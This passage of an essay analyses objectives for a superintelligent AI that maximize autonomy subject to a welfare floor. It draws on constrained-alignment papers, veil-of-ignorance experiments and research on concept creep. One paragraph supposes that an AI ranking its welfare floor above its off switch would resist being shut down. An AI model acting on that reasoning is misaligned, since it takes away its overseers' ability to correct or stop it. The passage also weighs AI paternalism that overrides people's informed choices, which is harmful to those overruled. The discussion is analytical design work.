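where *W* is the worst-off person's welfare and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is what the AI will pay in autonomy for a point of welfare. At a price of 0, the AI leaves people alone. Once λ passes 1/3, offering help scores higher, because it gains three points of welfare for one point of autonomy. Once λ passes 3, managing people's lives scores higher still, because it gains two more points of welfare for six of autonomy.

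The AI needs the smallest multiplier, or weight on welfare in its objective, that keeps welfare from falling below the floor. With a floor of 3, that multiplier is zero, because leaving people alone already keeps welfare above the floor. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a paper on steering language models, describes the multiplier as how sensitive the main aim is to a change in the minimum.

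If the AI can choose between policies at random and welfare only has to reach the floor on average, it would meet a floor of 6 by offering help two times in three and leaving people alone otherwise. Average autonomy would be 9⅓, but one time in three the worst-off person would end up with a welfare of 4. Each point added to the floor lowers average autonomy by a third of a point up to a floor of 7, and by three points above that.

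Language models provide the closest working examples. Developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewarding answers that score well on a model of people's judgements. Dai and colleagues set out a constrained version in 2023 that maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold, which amounts to a floor on harmlessness.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, during this kind of training, the multiplier rose while the model's harmfulness exceeded the threshold and fell once it was within the threshold. Loosening the threshold made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers chose a value of 1.495 because it balanced the two well. That is a reasonable way to tune a chatbot, but with a welfare guarantee, people are supposed to fix the minimum first and then accept whatever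 losses it causes elsewhere.

A floor for every person also needs more than one penalty weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each hard constraint its own penalty weight, called a multiplier, and combines the softer aims with fixed weights. With a floor for each of eight billion people, the AI would need eight billion multipliers. Most would be zero, and the rest would identify the people whose protection reduced others' freedom.

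*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the multiplier method doesn't guarantee an answer that is both safe and as helpful as possible. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the model is over the limit, much like the finite weight *K* on shortfalls. The limit still holds only on average, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Similarly, a welfare floor that held only on average across people could be met while some were destitute, if others were well off enough.

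### When no policy meets the floor

Nothing in the example reaches a floor of 10, so the formula has no solution. If the AI uses a penalty on the shortfall, it will keep raising the penalty because the shortfall never closes. Once the penalty passes 3, the AI will manage people's lives, and the worst-off person will still be a point short. An impossible floor can therefore take away as much freedom as a very high one that can be reached.

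One remedy is to cap the weight on the floor, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its language-model experiment. With a cap of 2, the AI would only offer help, even with a floor of 10. But it would do the same with a floor of 8, which it could have met, so the cap turns the guarantee into a strong preference.

An AI with a welfare floor might also keep trying policies in search of one that works, which would mean experimenting on people's lives. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) found in simulations that an agent's exploration does not settle when its target is too high.

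### Ranking the aims, or settling for enough

A designer could rank welfare strictly above autonomy without setting any threshold. In the example, the AI would then always manage people's lives, because that gives the highest welfare, 9. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study rankings of this type in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. If any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative, no single score can represent the agent's preferences. It takes two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. In their illustration, an agent gives up a large reward when the route to it is more dangerous, but takes it when both routes are equally safe. Under a ranking this strict, a tiny risk can outweigh any benefit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot that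 won't drive out for coffee because it might kill someone on the way.

A strict ranking becomes a floor if the AI stops counting welfare above *F*. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this by capping the value of the first aim at its threshold. With a floor of 6, the three policies score 4, 6 and 6 on welfare, and autonomy breaks the tie in favour of offering help. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the threshold as the value above which the user no longer cares about improvements, which is close to what sufficientarians mean by "enough".

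The economist Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing* is looser. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) quotes his remark from 1955 that a player needs only to look for a "good" move, not the "best" one. Simon was describing people with limited knowledge, time and ability to calculate. A superintelligence would need this shortcut less, though its designers might still want it to avoid pushing any aim to an extreme. But an AI that accepts the first policy to reach a welfare of 6 might settle on managing people's lives, since the welfare of 9 that this produces also meets the threshold.

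The designs compare as follows:

| Objective | Floor of 3 | Floor of 6 | Floor of 8 | Floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize autonomy subject to the floor | Leave alone | Offer help | Manage | No solution |
| Lose 5 points of autonomy per point of shortfall | Leave alone | Offer help | Offer help | Manage |
| Rank welfare first, with no threshold | Manage | Manage | Manage | Manage |
| Rank welfare up to the floor first, then autonomy | Leave alone | Offer help | Manage | Manage |
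| Accept any policy that reaches the floor | Any of the three | Offer help or manage | Manage | No solution |

A designer could also set a minimum for autonomy. A minimum of 8 would prevent the AI from ever managing people's lives. With a welfare floor of 8 as well, no policy would meet both minimums, and the AI would have to ask people which one to lower.

The floor's rank among the AI's other aims also matters, because it affects whether the AI would let people switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks keeping the off switch working above ordinary tasks, and enforces this order by giving each aim a larger weight than the one below it. If the welfare floor counted as an ordinary task, people could switch the AI off even when someone would then fall below the floor. But the AI would have a reason to resist being switched off in such cases if the floor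 ranked above the off switch.

### A floor on what people are able to do

The formula fails for Denis because it measures how people end up. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes a model that measures what people are able to do instead. The model starts from the set of lives open to a person, given her resources, her characteristics and the society around her. It then sets a minimum for each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, adjusted for people whose disabilities put some levels out of reach. The person's *real freedom* is the set of lives open to her that each meet all ten minimums. Every person is entitled to have at least one life in that set, but she doesn't have to choose it.

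The model mathematically distinguishes guaranteeing access to a good from guaranteeing its use. Such a constraint would not require the AI to overrule Denis while he could still accept treatment.

London and Heidari add a second condition that an interaction must not take away the lives a person values most unless it leaves her something at least as good by her own standards. They respect a person's choice to work very long hours because the job fulfils her, but think society can reasonably restrict activities as dangerous as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the case for paternalism holds.

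They illustrate that case with a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, until his friend pulls him off. The friend is justified because he knows what the man would choose if he were well informed, the man is missing a fact that would change his mind, there is no time to tell him, and the interference is not out of proportion to the mistake. Denis isn't missing any fact, so the AI may not override him. A superintelligence might know people's values better than any friend could, but it could also nearly always tell them the missing fact in time, so these conditions would justify its interference less often than a friend's.

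London and Heidari intend the model to give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary. They say that automating compliance with it would raise serious ethical and technical problems.

### Hiding the floor inside a score

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, tried to build protection into a single score for judging how far an economy should automate. The score multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a collapse in any one of them sharply lowers the total. Agency falls if pay drops below a living wage.

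He then trained simulated agents for government, industry and the population on the score alone. In the version modelled on the United States, they automated 30 to 40 hours of the working week. Wellbeing rose to more than twice its starting value because people had more free time, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. Stability stayed near 1, so the score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7. Because the factors are multiplied, the score would fall to zero if any one of them did, but here the doubling of wellbeing more than made up for the loss of about a quarter of agency.

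Kandasamy concludes that pay had fallen below the living wage, and that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. The fall in agency doesn't show how far pay dropped, because his formula also lowers agency when workers don't get to use the hours that automation saves. The result comes from one simulation with assumed parameters, but it supports keeping a floor as a separate constraint.

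### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple (davidad) also relies on constraints in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions) is the conjecture that there is a set of features of the world's future, each understandable to humans and scored at 0 or below, such that keeping them all near 0 makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and that an AI could feasibly do this. If this is right, nobody would have to specify everything that people value to keep humanity safe.

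In his plan, people and AI tools would build a formal model of the world. Before anyone deployed a policy, software would prove limits on how badly it could perform in that model. The proof would protect people only as far as the model matched reality. He expected the list of conditions to include some minimum of good things, such as access to enough resources to maintain at least one's previous standard of living. This positive floor is unusual because it is higher for the rich than for the poor.

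Dalrymple hoped to base many of the conditions on boundaries that the AI should not cross, such as the one around a person's body. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes his view that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside the boundary. It also includes a contributor's doubt that any finite list of rules would be enough to ensure safety.

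The hypothesis remains untested. Dalrymple meant the system as a stopgap, perhaps limited to some decades, while people worked on more ambitious goals. In 2024 he noted that his later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had made much of the draft outdated.

### What the formula leaves unsolved

All these designs assume that the AI can measure welfare and autonomy. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* shows how rough such a measure can be even for a simpler quantity. The researchers had a small language model write 20 answers to each test prompt and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so this cut-off seemed good enough. With that threshold, their method beat the best earlier one by 22.3 per cent in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness. If a measure of welfare were this rough, nearly one in ten people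 scored as safe could be destitute.

Such errors get worse when the AI chooses between many policies. If its welfare estimates are all slightly wrong, the policies that leave people most alone and still appear to meet the floor will tend to be ones whose welfare it has overestimated, and it will choose one of them. A designer could add a safety margin, but if the true minimum is 6.5, a margin of one point raises the floor to 7.5, and the AI then manages people instead of making them offers.

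Autonomy is just as easy to mismeasure. London and Heidari note that a new option may make no difference to how someone's life goes. An AI that scored autonomy by counting options could forbid Denis to bet and restore his score by giving him more brands of toothpaste to choose from.

Welfare and autonomy may not be separate quantities. In the economic model in *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026), a person's welfare depends on her rights to decide as well as on what she has. If being managed lowered the worst-off person's welfare from 9 to 6, no policy in the example would meet a floor of 8, because the management meant to keep her above the floor would put her below it.

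The AI could also meet the floor by persuading people to want less, as it could with Frankfurt's standard of contentment. If welfare means getting what one wants, this policy might score 9 on welfare, and 10 on autonomy because people would still make all their own choices. It would then beat the other three policies at any floor above 4. Perrier holds that satisfying a preference that someone else induced is not equivalent to satisfying one that a person formed herself. An AI that respected this difference would need to know where each preference came from.

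Alternatively, the system could judge each person's welfare by the values she held before it influenced her. But people often change their values for good reasons, and after a generation living alongside a superintelligence, few would have any values it had not influenced. London and Heidari treat values as fixed in their model and leave changes in values to later work.

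## Experiments on whether people choose a floor

Suppose people have to choose a rule for dividing income before any of them knows their own share. John Rawls called this condition a *veil of ignorance*. It is meant to make the choice fair, since people who don't know which position they will hold have no reason to favour any of them. Rawls thought they would make the poorest person as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average.

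Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tried to recreate the veil of ignorance in a laboratory with students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Most groups chose a guaranteed minimum income with no limit on what anyone could have above it, rather than either rule.

### How the experiment worked

Students in groups of five first read about four principles:

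- Maximize the lowest income.
- Maximize the average income.
- Maximize the average income after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group must state in dollars.
- Maximize the average income while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a limit, which the group must also state.

The third principle has the same structure as an AI objective that maximizes autonomy subject to a welfare floor, but it uses income in place of both autonomy and welfare.

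The students ranked the principles and took a test to show that they understood them. In the basic version they then practised four times. Each student picked a principle, which selected one of four income distributions, and drew a slip of paper that assigned an income class. The researchers paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. One practice round used these figures:

| Distribution | High class | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low class | Average, given the size of each class |
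|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $28,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $35,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $23,500 |
| C | $30,000 | $29,000 | $28,000 | $27,000 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| D | $25,000 | $22,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $19,000 |

Maximizing the average income selects distribution C, and maximizing the lowest income selects D. A floor of $10,000 selects B, which has the highest average of the three distributions that meet that floor. A student who maximized the average and then drew the lowest income class earned 60 cents, and the slip showed that she would have earned $1.30 by maximizing the lowest income.

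Each group then had to choose one principle for all its members. Members could propose principles of their own. Discussion lasted at least five minutes and about twenty-five on average, and ended only when everyone agreed in a secret ballot to stop. A principle won if the whole group preferred it to every alternative in a series of secret votes. The researchers then picked a distribution that fitted the principle, and a random draw gave each member an income class. If a group couldn't agree, the researchers picked the distribution at random. Members could earn up to about $40 at this stage, and they didn't know in advance which distributions were available.

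### What the groups chose

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision, 63 (78 per cent) chose the floor, ten chose the highest average, seven chose a limit on the gap, and only one chose Rawls's principle. Another seven groups, all in Warsaw, reached no agreement, but the researchers there stopped the discussion at the first impasse. The North American groups could keep talking, and all of them eventually agreed.

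Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether their wording had steered people. They removed every mention of justice for six groups, and four of these still chose the floor. They also gave some groups a $40 credit and had them decide how to share losses from it, expecting the fear of loss to turn people towards Rawls's principle. None of the 16 groups that did this with ordinary stakes chose his principle, and five chose to maximize average income.

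The recorded discussions show why the floor was popular. One student said, "I don't want to see people starve to death", but didn't want anybody to limit their own income. Others argued that a minimum gives poor people a chance to eat properly, get an education and escape poverty, or that without one there would be more crime, which hurts everybody. Most of the arguments against a higher floor were about work. One student said that with $18,000 guaranteed, people wouldn't bother with a degree. Some wanted to support only those who can't support themselves.

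Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity. But they wouldn't necessarily give up almost everything else to make the worst outcome slightly better, as Rawls's principle would require.

But the floor principle had an advantage over most of its rivals, because each group could choose its own floor. In the practice round above, a floor of $6,000 selects C, just as maximizing the average does, and a floor of $13,000 selects D, just as Rawls's principle does. Students who disagreed about redistribution could therefore agree on the principle and argue about the amount. The floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. The average was $11,272 in Florida, $10,983 in Maryland and $10,269 in Manitoba, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat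 as the poverty level. The nine Polish groups set an average floor of $19,733.

Students' backgrounds didn't predict how high a group set its floor, but their attitudes to redistribution accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between groups. Attitudes and location together accounted for 57 per cent. The veil seems to have led groups to agree that there should be a floor, but not to agree much on its height.

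Individual preferences were also less uniform than group decisions. Before any discussion, 57 per cent of students ranked the floor first, and 70 per cent did so after their group had decided. Every member personally preferred the adopted principle in only 20 of the 76 unanimous groups, and in the rest at least one member compromised.

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), an earlier article from the same project, found weak signs of self-interest. Support for the floor was slightly lower among students whose parents paid more of their college costs and slightly higher among those who relied more on loans. The correlations were below 0.2, so the veil mostly kept students' knowledge of their own prospects from affecting their choices.

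### Working under a floor

In 28 sessions, students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. After each of three rounds, the researchers taxed the higher earners to bring anyone below the floor up to it. Eighteen groups, which are included in the totals above, chose their own principle. The researchers imposed a floor of $9,900 on the other ten.

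In the groups that chose their own principle, students who received transfers made 3.7 corrections in the first round and 5.4 in the last, even though a top-up floor gives low earners little reason to try. Where the researchers imposed the floor, recipients went from 3.2 to 3.1. Taxpayers' output rose slightly in both settings. Students under an imposed floor were also less satisfied with it at first, but the difference had halved after three rounds.

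A floor that designers built into a superintelligence on everyone's behalf would be more like the imposed floor than the chosen one. The result suggests that people's attitude to a floor depends partly on whether they had a say in it, but the evidence is thin. Only 21 recipients worked under the imposed floor, and their groups had no discussion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the floor from the effect of talking about it. The sessions lasted only an hour or two, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that enthusiasm for redistribution might fade over a longer period.

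In one pilot session, a student who had earned a lot learned that another student had found no mistakes. When the next round began, he put down his pencil and watched her. After about a minute he saw that she was working hard but was bad at the task, and he picked up his pencil again. People who accept a floor for those who try may be less willing to accept one for Denis, who earns a wage and bets most of it.

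### Individuals who weigh several principles

In *Doing Rawls Justice* (2003), Michelbach, Scott and colleagues removed personal stakes by asking participants to advise an imaginary society to which they didn't belong. Participants rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. Average income ranged from $32,000 to $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth. The chart of each distribution showed a poverty line, and the researchers varied what they told participants about how much people's incomes depended on merit.

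Participants tended to weigh several principles at once, and the weights varied with sex and race. A considerable minority ranked the distributions as Rawls would have. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had also included such a minority, although only one of their 81 groups chose his principle. About one student in ten ranked it first at the start, and about one in 25 after the group decision. If one person in ten holds a view and groups of five form at random, people with that view will be a majority in fewer than one group in a hundred, so group decisions can make the view look much rarer than it is.

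Michelbach and colleagues also discuss a 1993 experiment by Mitchell and others, in which people tended to prefer equality to a higher average when they learned that luck largely explained incomes. Michelbach's group doubts that the experiment supports Rawls as strongly as Mitchell's group claimed. But if a superintelligence did most of the work, people's incomes would depend much less on effort, and support for a modest floor with no limit above it might weaken.

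Another experiment found much the same pattern of preferences as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, a study of how the number of women in a group affects its discussions, gave 94 groups of five a similar choice of principles. The participants were aged 18 to 78 but averaged only 28. On average they ranked the floor principle 1.59 out of 4, where 1 is best. Eleven per cent ranked maximizing the lowest income first, and 16 per cent ranked having no taxes or redistribution first.

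These groups set an average floor of $27,074, but the amounts ranged from nothing to $50,000. Prices had risen since the first experiments, so this average doesn't show that people had become more generous. The voting rule may have affected the amount. Among mixed groups that decided by majority, those with more women than men set floors about $3,600 higher. Among mixed groups that had to be unanimous, the balance of men and women made almost no difference, but groups with a liberal majority set floors about $8,300 higher. Both estimates are imprecise, but if they are right, the voting rule used to set an AI's floor would affect how high the floor was.

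### The same experiment with AI agents

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. They instructed the agents to behave like college students. The agents spoke in turn for a limited number of rounds, received imaginary money, and could not propose new principles.

The main run used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Other runs replaced them with three Chinese models (from the DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen families) or three other American ones (from OpenAI and xAI), or changed the language in which the agents worked. The table shows how many groups chose each principle:

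| Groups | Highest average with a floor | Highest lowest income | Highest average | Highest average with a limited gap | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Gemini models | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| English-speaking agents | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
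| Mandarin-speaking agents | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| Spanish-speaking agents | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups converged more strongly than the human ones, because 29 of 33 AI groups chose the floor, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. Much of this difference comes from the seven human groups that reached no agreement. The paper's human figures match the basic version of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, so these seven are the Polish groups that the researchers cut short. Among groups that did agree, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose the floor, which reduces the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 11.

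The variation among the AI groups is harder to dismiss. Among groups of Chinese models, almost as many chose Rawls's principle as chose the floor. Three models are too few to show that a model's country of origin matters, but the choice of model clearly does. Language had a different effect. Spanish-speaking agents often failed to agree, but 17 of the 19 groups that did agree chose the floor.

The agents' answers are weak evidence about what people want. Their training text probably included discussions of Rawls, and perhaps of this experiment, so they could have repeated a familiar answer without working it out. Deck and colleagues call such findings snapshots, since developers keep replacing the models. The variation between models would also matter to an AI that simulated people's discussions to work out which floor they prefer. Its answer might depend on which model it used, and nobody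 would have a human result to check it against.

Even a perfect simulation would not show whether the popular choice was right. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a principle people consistently choose under impartial conditions has a claim to be just. Deck and colleagues warn against treating agreement with human opinion as proof that an AI's judgement is ethically sound. A designer can accept this warning and still prefer a floor that most people would choose, because people are more likely to cooperate with it.

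### From a guaranteed income to a guardian

The students had to imagine a democracy of "moderate scarcity", and they kept the floor low mainly because they worried about cost and incentives. Both worries would shrink if a superintelligence produced most of what people needed. The same students might then set a much higher floor, or see no reason to prefer a floor to Rawls's principle, so their choice of about $11,000 is very weak evidence of how high an AI's floor should be.

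Once the floor was set, the participants wanted the highest average income, which is not the same as freedom. Students who rejected a limit on the income gap often did so because they hoped to earn a lot, and a few spoke of a free society. But an AI that kept the floor and managed everyone's career to raise the average would have satisfied the principle they chose. Their choice is evidence that people don't want incomes levelled, and it doesn't show whether they would want an AI to leave their lives alone.

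The floor in these experiments also took nothing from the people it helped. It gave them money to spend as they liked, and taxpayers bore any loss. If an AI treated Denis's foot against his will, the loss would fall on Denis, the person it was protecting. A student behind the veil might insure against poverty and still refuse to let anyone overrule her informed decisions. She might also accept being overruled, if she feared what she would do when desperate.

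A laboratory experiment could test this more directly. Participants would earn money by correcting texts, and the experimenter would then offer each of them a risky bet. Each group would decide beforehand, without knowing who would be tempted, whether the experimenter could block any bet that might take someone below the floor. A group could consistently vote for a guaranteed income and against blocking bets, because a guaranteed income gives people money, while blocking bets takes a choice away from them.

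## Experiments and arguments on whether floors rise

The students in the laboratory set a floor once, and it applied for an hour or two. A superintelligence might maintain a floor for centuries, and over that time the floor might gradually rise or widen, a process called *floor creep*. If this went on long enough, a hybrid target would become plain welfare promotion without anyone having chosen that.

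### The argument in steps

The argument that creep is likely runs as follows:

1. People set the floor at the height where the welfare gained by raising it slightly equals the freedom lost.
2. Cheaper or better help increases the welfare gained from a higher floor and leaves the loss of freedom unchanged.
3. So whenever help gets cheaper or better, the height at which gain and loss are equal goes up.
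4. A benevolent superintelligence would keep making help cheaper and better.
5. The floor therefore keeps rising for as long as people, or the AI, reset it by the same rule.

Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 10. Raising a floor of height *F* gains *q* × (10 − *F*) in welfare per point, where *q* measures how good the available help is, and loses *F* in freedom per point. Gain and loss are equal at *F* = 10*q* / (1 + *q*), so the floor is 5 when *q* is 1, 8 when *q* is 4, and 9 when *q* is 9. The floor rises only because the AI gets better at helping, while people care about freedom as much as before.

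The weakest step is the claim that the loss of freedom stays the same. If the floor only guarantees access to help, raising it takes no choices away from the people it covers, so the argument mainly applies to floors that people can't refuse. Better help also changes who refuses. Denis didn't want to live by a clinic's timetable, and a cure that took one afternoon might remove his objection. The people who still refused an easy cure would probably be those who cared most about refusing, so overruling them would be a greater loss to each of them.

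People could also treat a floor as a fixed promise instead of setting it by weighing gains against losses. Cheaper help would then give the AI no reason to raise it. But whoever can revise the promise will probably consider cost, as the students did when they kept their floors low.

### How one step leads to another

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has described several ways in which a modest law can make a sweeping one more likely, even if many supporters of the modest law oppose the sweeping one. One step can make the next one cheaper. A city that already has street cameras can add face recognition cheaply, and an AI that already watches everyone for signs of agony would need no new equipment to watch for sadness. A law can also change attitudes, because people tend to assume that what the law does is acceptable. And people seldom fight changes that look small, so a floor could rise from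 5 to 8 in thirty steps of a tenth of a point without a campaign against any of them.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that paternalist policies are especially prone to this kind of expansion. These policies range by degrees from a default that people can change with one click, to one that takes a long form to change, to a ban. Their aim of helping people get what they really want is also vague enough to justify the next step. Rizzo and Whitman add that policymakers have the same biases as the people they are trying to help. A superintelligence might not have those biases, but the people who revised its floor would.

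These mechanisms explain how a floor could creep upward, but not how often it would. Governments have raised some minimums and left others unchanged, and the World Bank has raised its international poverty line.

### Creep or moral progress

A floor can also rise because people come to see that it was too low. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term *concept creep* for the broadening, in recent decades, of concepts of harm such as bullying, trauma, prejudice and mental disorder. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, describe two forms of it. In vertical creep, a concept extends to milder cases, as when "trauma" comes to include hearing about someone else's ordeal. In horizontal creep, it extends to new kinds of cases, as when "bullying" comes to include behavior in the office as well as the schoolyard. Vertical creep would raise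 a floor against extreme suffering, and horizontal creep would extend it to more kinds of suffering.

Haslam attributes the change to a growing sensitivity to harm. McGrath and Haslam note that people on the political left often see this as an expansion of moral concern, while people on the right often see it as over-sensitivity. The first view is clearly right about some cases. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) cites Haslam's observation that "abuse" now includes emotional abuse and neglect. Few people would want to return to the narrower meaning. If people in 1900 had built a superintelligence and permanently fixed its floor, it would probably have left many neglected children with their parents.

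A rising floor looks most like progress when people know they are changing it and can give reasons, while "creep" fits better when the standard changes without anyone noticing.

Kitsik explains that if a university has publicly committed itself to dealing with sexual harassment, its rector has to act on whatever people come to call sexual harassment, whether or not the term moves her. An AI built to prevent "extreme suffering" would be committed in the same way, and more firmly. If people began to describe ordinary heartbreak as extreme suffering, the AI might start to intervene over it, even if its written floor had never been raised.

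People also differ in how broadly they define harm. McGrath and Haslam had 350 Americans rate short stories as examples of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. Those who defined one of these concepts more broadly tended to define the others more broadly too, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. The choice of who applies a floor may therefore raise or lower it in every area of life at once.

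### What happens when bad cases become rare

An effective floor makes the conditions it rules out rare, and that rarity may itself change people's judgement. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues reported seven experiments on this with Harvard students. In the basic version, a computer showed each student 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each. The student pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in stages to 6 per cent for one group and stayed at half for the other.

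By the end, the group that saw fewer blue dots was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The group with a steady share judged the dots as it had at the start. The other experiments changed the warning, the instructions, the speed of the change or the thing judged:

| What students judged | Students analysed | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | Blue dots became rare | "Blue" widened |
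| Dots | 39 | The same, after a warning that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" widened |
| Dots | 91 | The same, with instructions to stay consistent and a cash bonus for some students | "Blue" widened in every group that saw fewer blue dots |
| Dots | 37 | Blue dots became rare gradually for some and suddenly for others | "Blue" widened about equally in both groups |
| Dots | 22 | Blue dots became more common | "Blue" narrowed |
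| Faces | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | "Threat" widened |
| Research proposals | 84 | Unethical proposals became rare | "Unethical" widened |

The bonus seems to have helped a little, but simply telling people to be consistent does not. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for the widening was 22.0 without instructions, 27.8 with an instruction to be consistent, and 15.3 with both the instruction and the bonus. These coefficients are only a rough guide to the size of the shift. The bonus was also modest, at $10 each for the five most consistent students.

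The experiment with research proposals comes closest to judging who is below a welfare floor. Each student acted as an ethics board and made 240 decisions to approve or reject a short proposal, drawn from a set of 273 that online volunteers had rated. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them that it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching instead. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about one in 25, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

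Levari and colleagues take no position on whether widening a concept is good or bad in general. They point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A floor that permits force should stay fixed, like the definition of assault.

The experiments leave some doubt about how far this applies to a floor. The students worked for a single session, nobody's welfare depended on their answers, and there is no official boundary between blue and purple. The widening also mostly affected cases in the middle, so the students didn't end up calling very purple dots blue. But the researchers controlled what the students saw next, whereas an AI would act on each judgement. The cases newly counted as below the floor would then become rare too, and the standard could widen again.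 Levari and colleagues suspect that institutions already do something like this when they judge new problems against a background that their own success has improved, but their experiments don't test whether the process would repeat.

Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, ran a similar experiment with 138 students in Germany. Each student read 240 statements about a person, such as "A person has few social contacts and tends to withdraw", and judged whether each described part of a mental illness. When statements that clearly described illness became rare, students counted more of the other statements as illness. The odds ratio was 1.66, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and the researchers call the effects small. They estimate that the experiment had only about a 65 per cent chance of detecting an effect of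 this size. Estimates from small experiments that find an effect tend to be too high, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Feedback reverses the direction

Airport screeners and radiologists usually make the opposite mistake, missing more weapons or tumours when these are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to whether people learn if their answers were right. They had 60 people judge coloured dots online, first with half the dots blue and then with one in ten, and analysed results from 51 of them. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. When blue dots became rare, people counted more dots as blue without feedback but fewer with it, even missing some of the bluest.

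Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track how often they say "yes" and, if they can, how often they are wrong. As blue dots become rarer, someone without feedback notices that she keeps saying "no", suspects that she has become too strict, and relaxes. Someone with feedback learns that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, so she becomes stricter. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who started with feedback did not widen their category after it stopped. This suggests that the effect of feedback can last for at least a few hundred judgements after the feedback ends.

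Expertise seems to weaken this effect of feedback without removing it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals whether blood cells in images were an abnormal type linked to leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became stricter when abnormal cells became rarer, but the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The paper describes the widening effect as weaker and less consistent than the tendency to miss rare cases, and suggests that it may depend on how clear the standard is. If so, creep should be a greater danger for a floor against "extreme suffering" than for one that guarantees a room and regular meals.

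### Whether AI judges drift

An AI that maintains a floor would make most of these judgements itself, and the human results may not carry over to it. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a neural network with a single memory unit, which kept a short memory of earlier inputs, to sort numbers into two groups. When one group became rare, the network did the opposite of Levari's students. It recognized every member of the common group but only 61 per cent of the rare one. The network had learned from correct answers, and people who get feedback make the same kind of mistake. But a network this small is weak evidence about systems that judge human suffering.

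Language models judge a sentence differently depending on how much harmful material surrounds it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had three small language models pick out toxic, offensive or hateful sentences from long numbered lists. The models did best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and worse when harm was very rare or made up half of it. Given one sentence at a time, they flagged far too many. One model marked 71 per cent of the sentences in a collection as hate speech, although human annotators had marked 38 per cent. When the sentences were in lists, the share it flagged was closer to the annotators' figure. The experiment compared separate prompts and didn't follow any model's standard over time.

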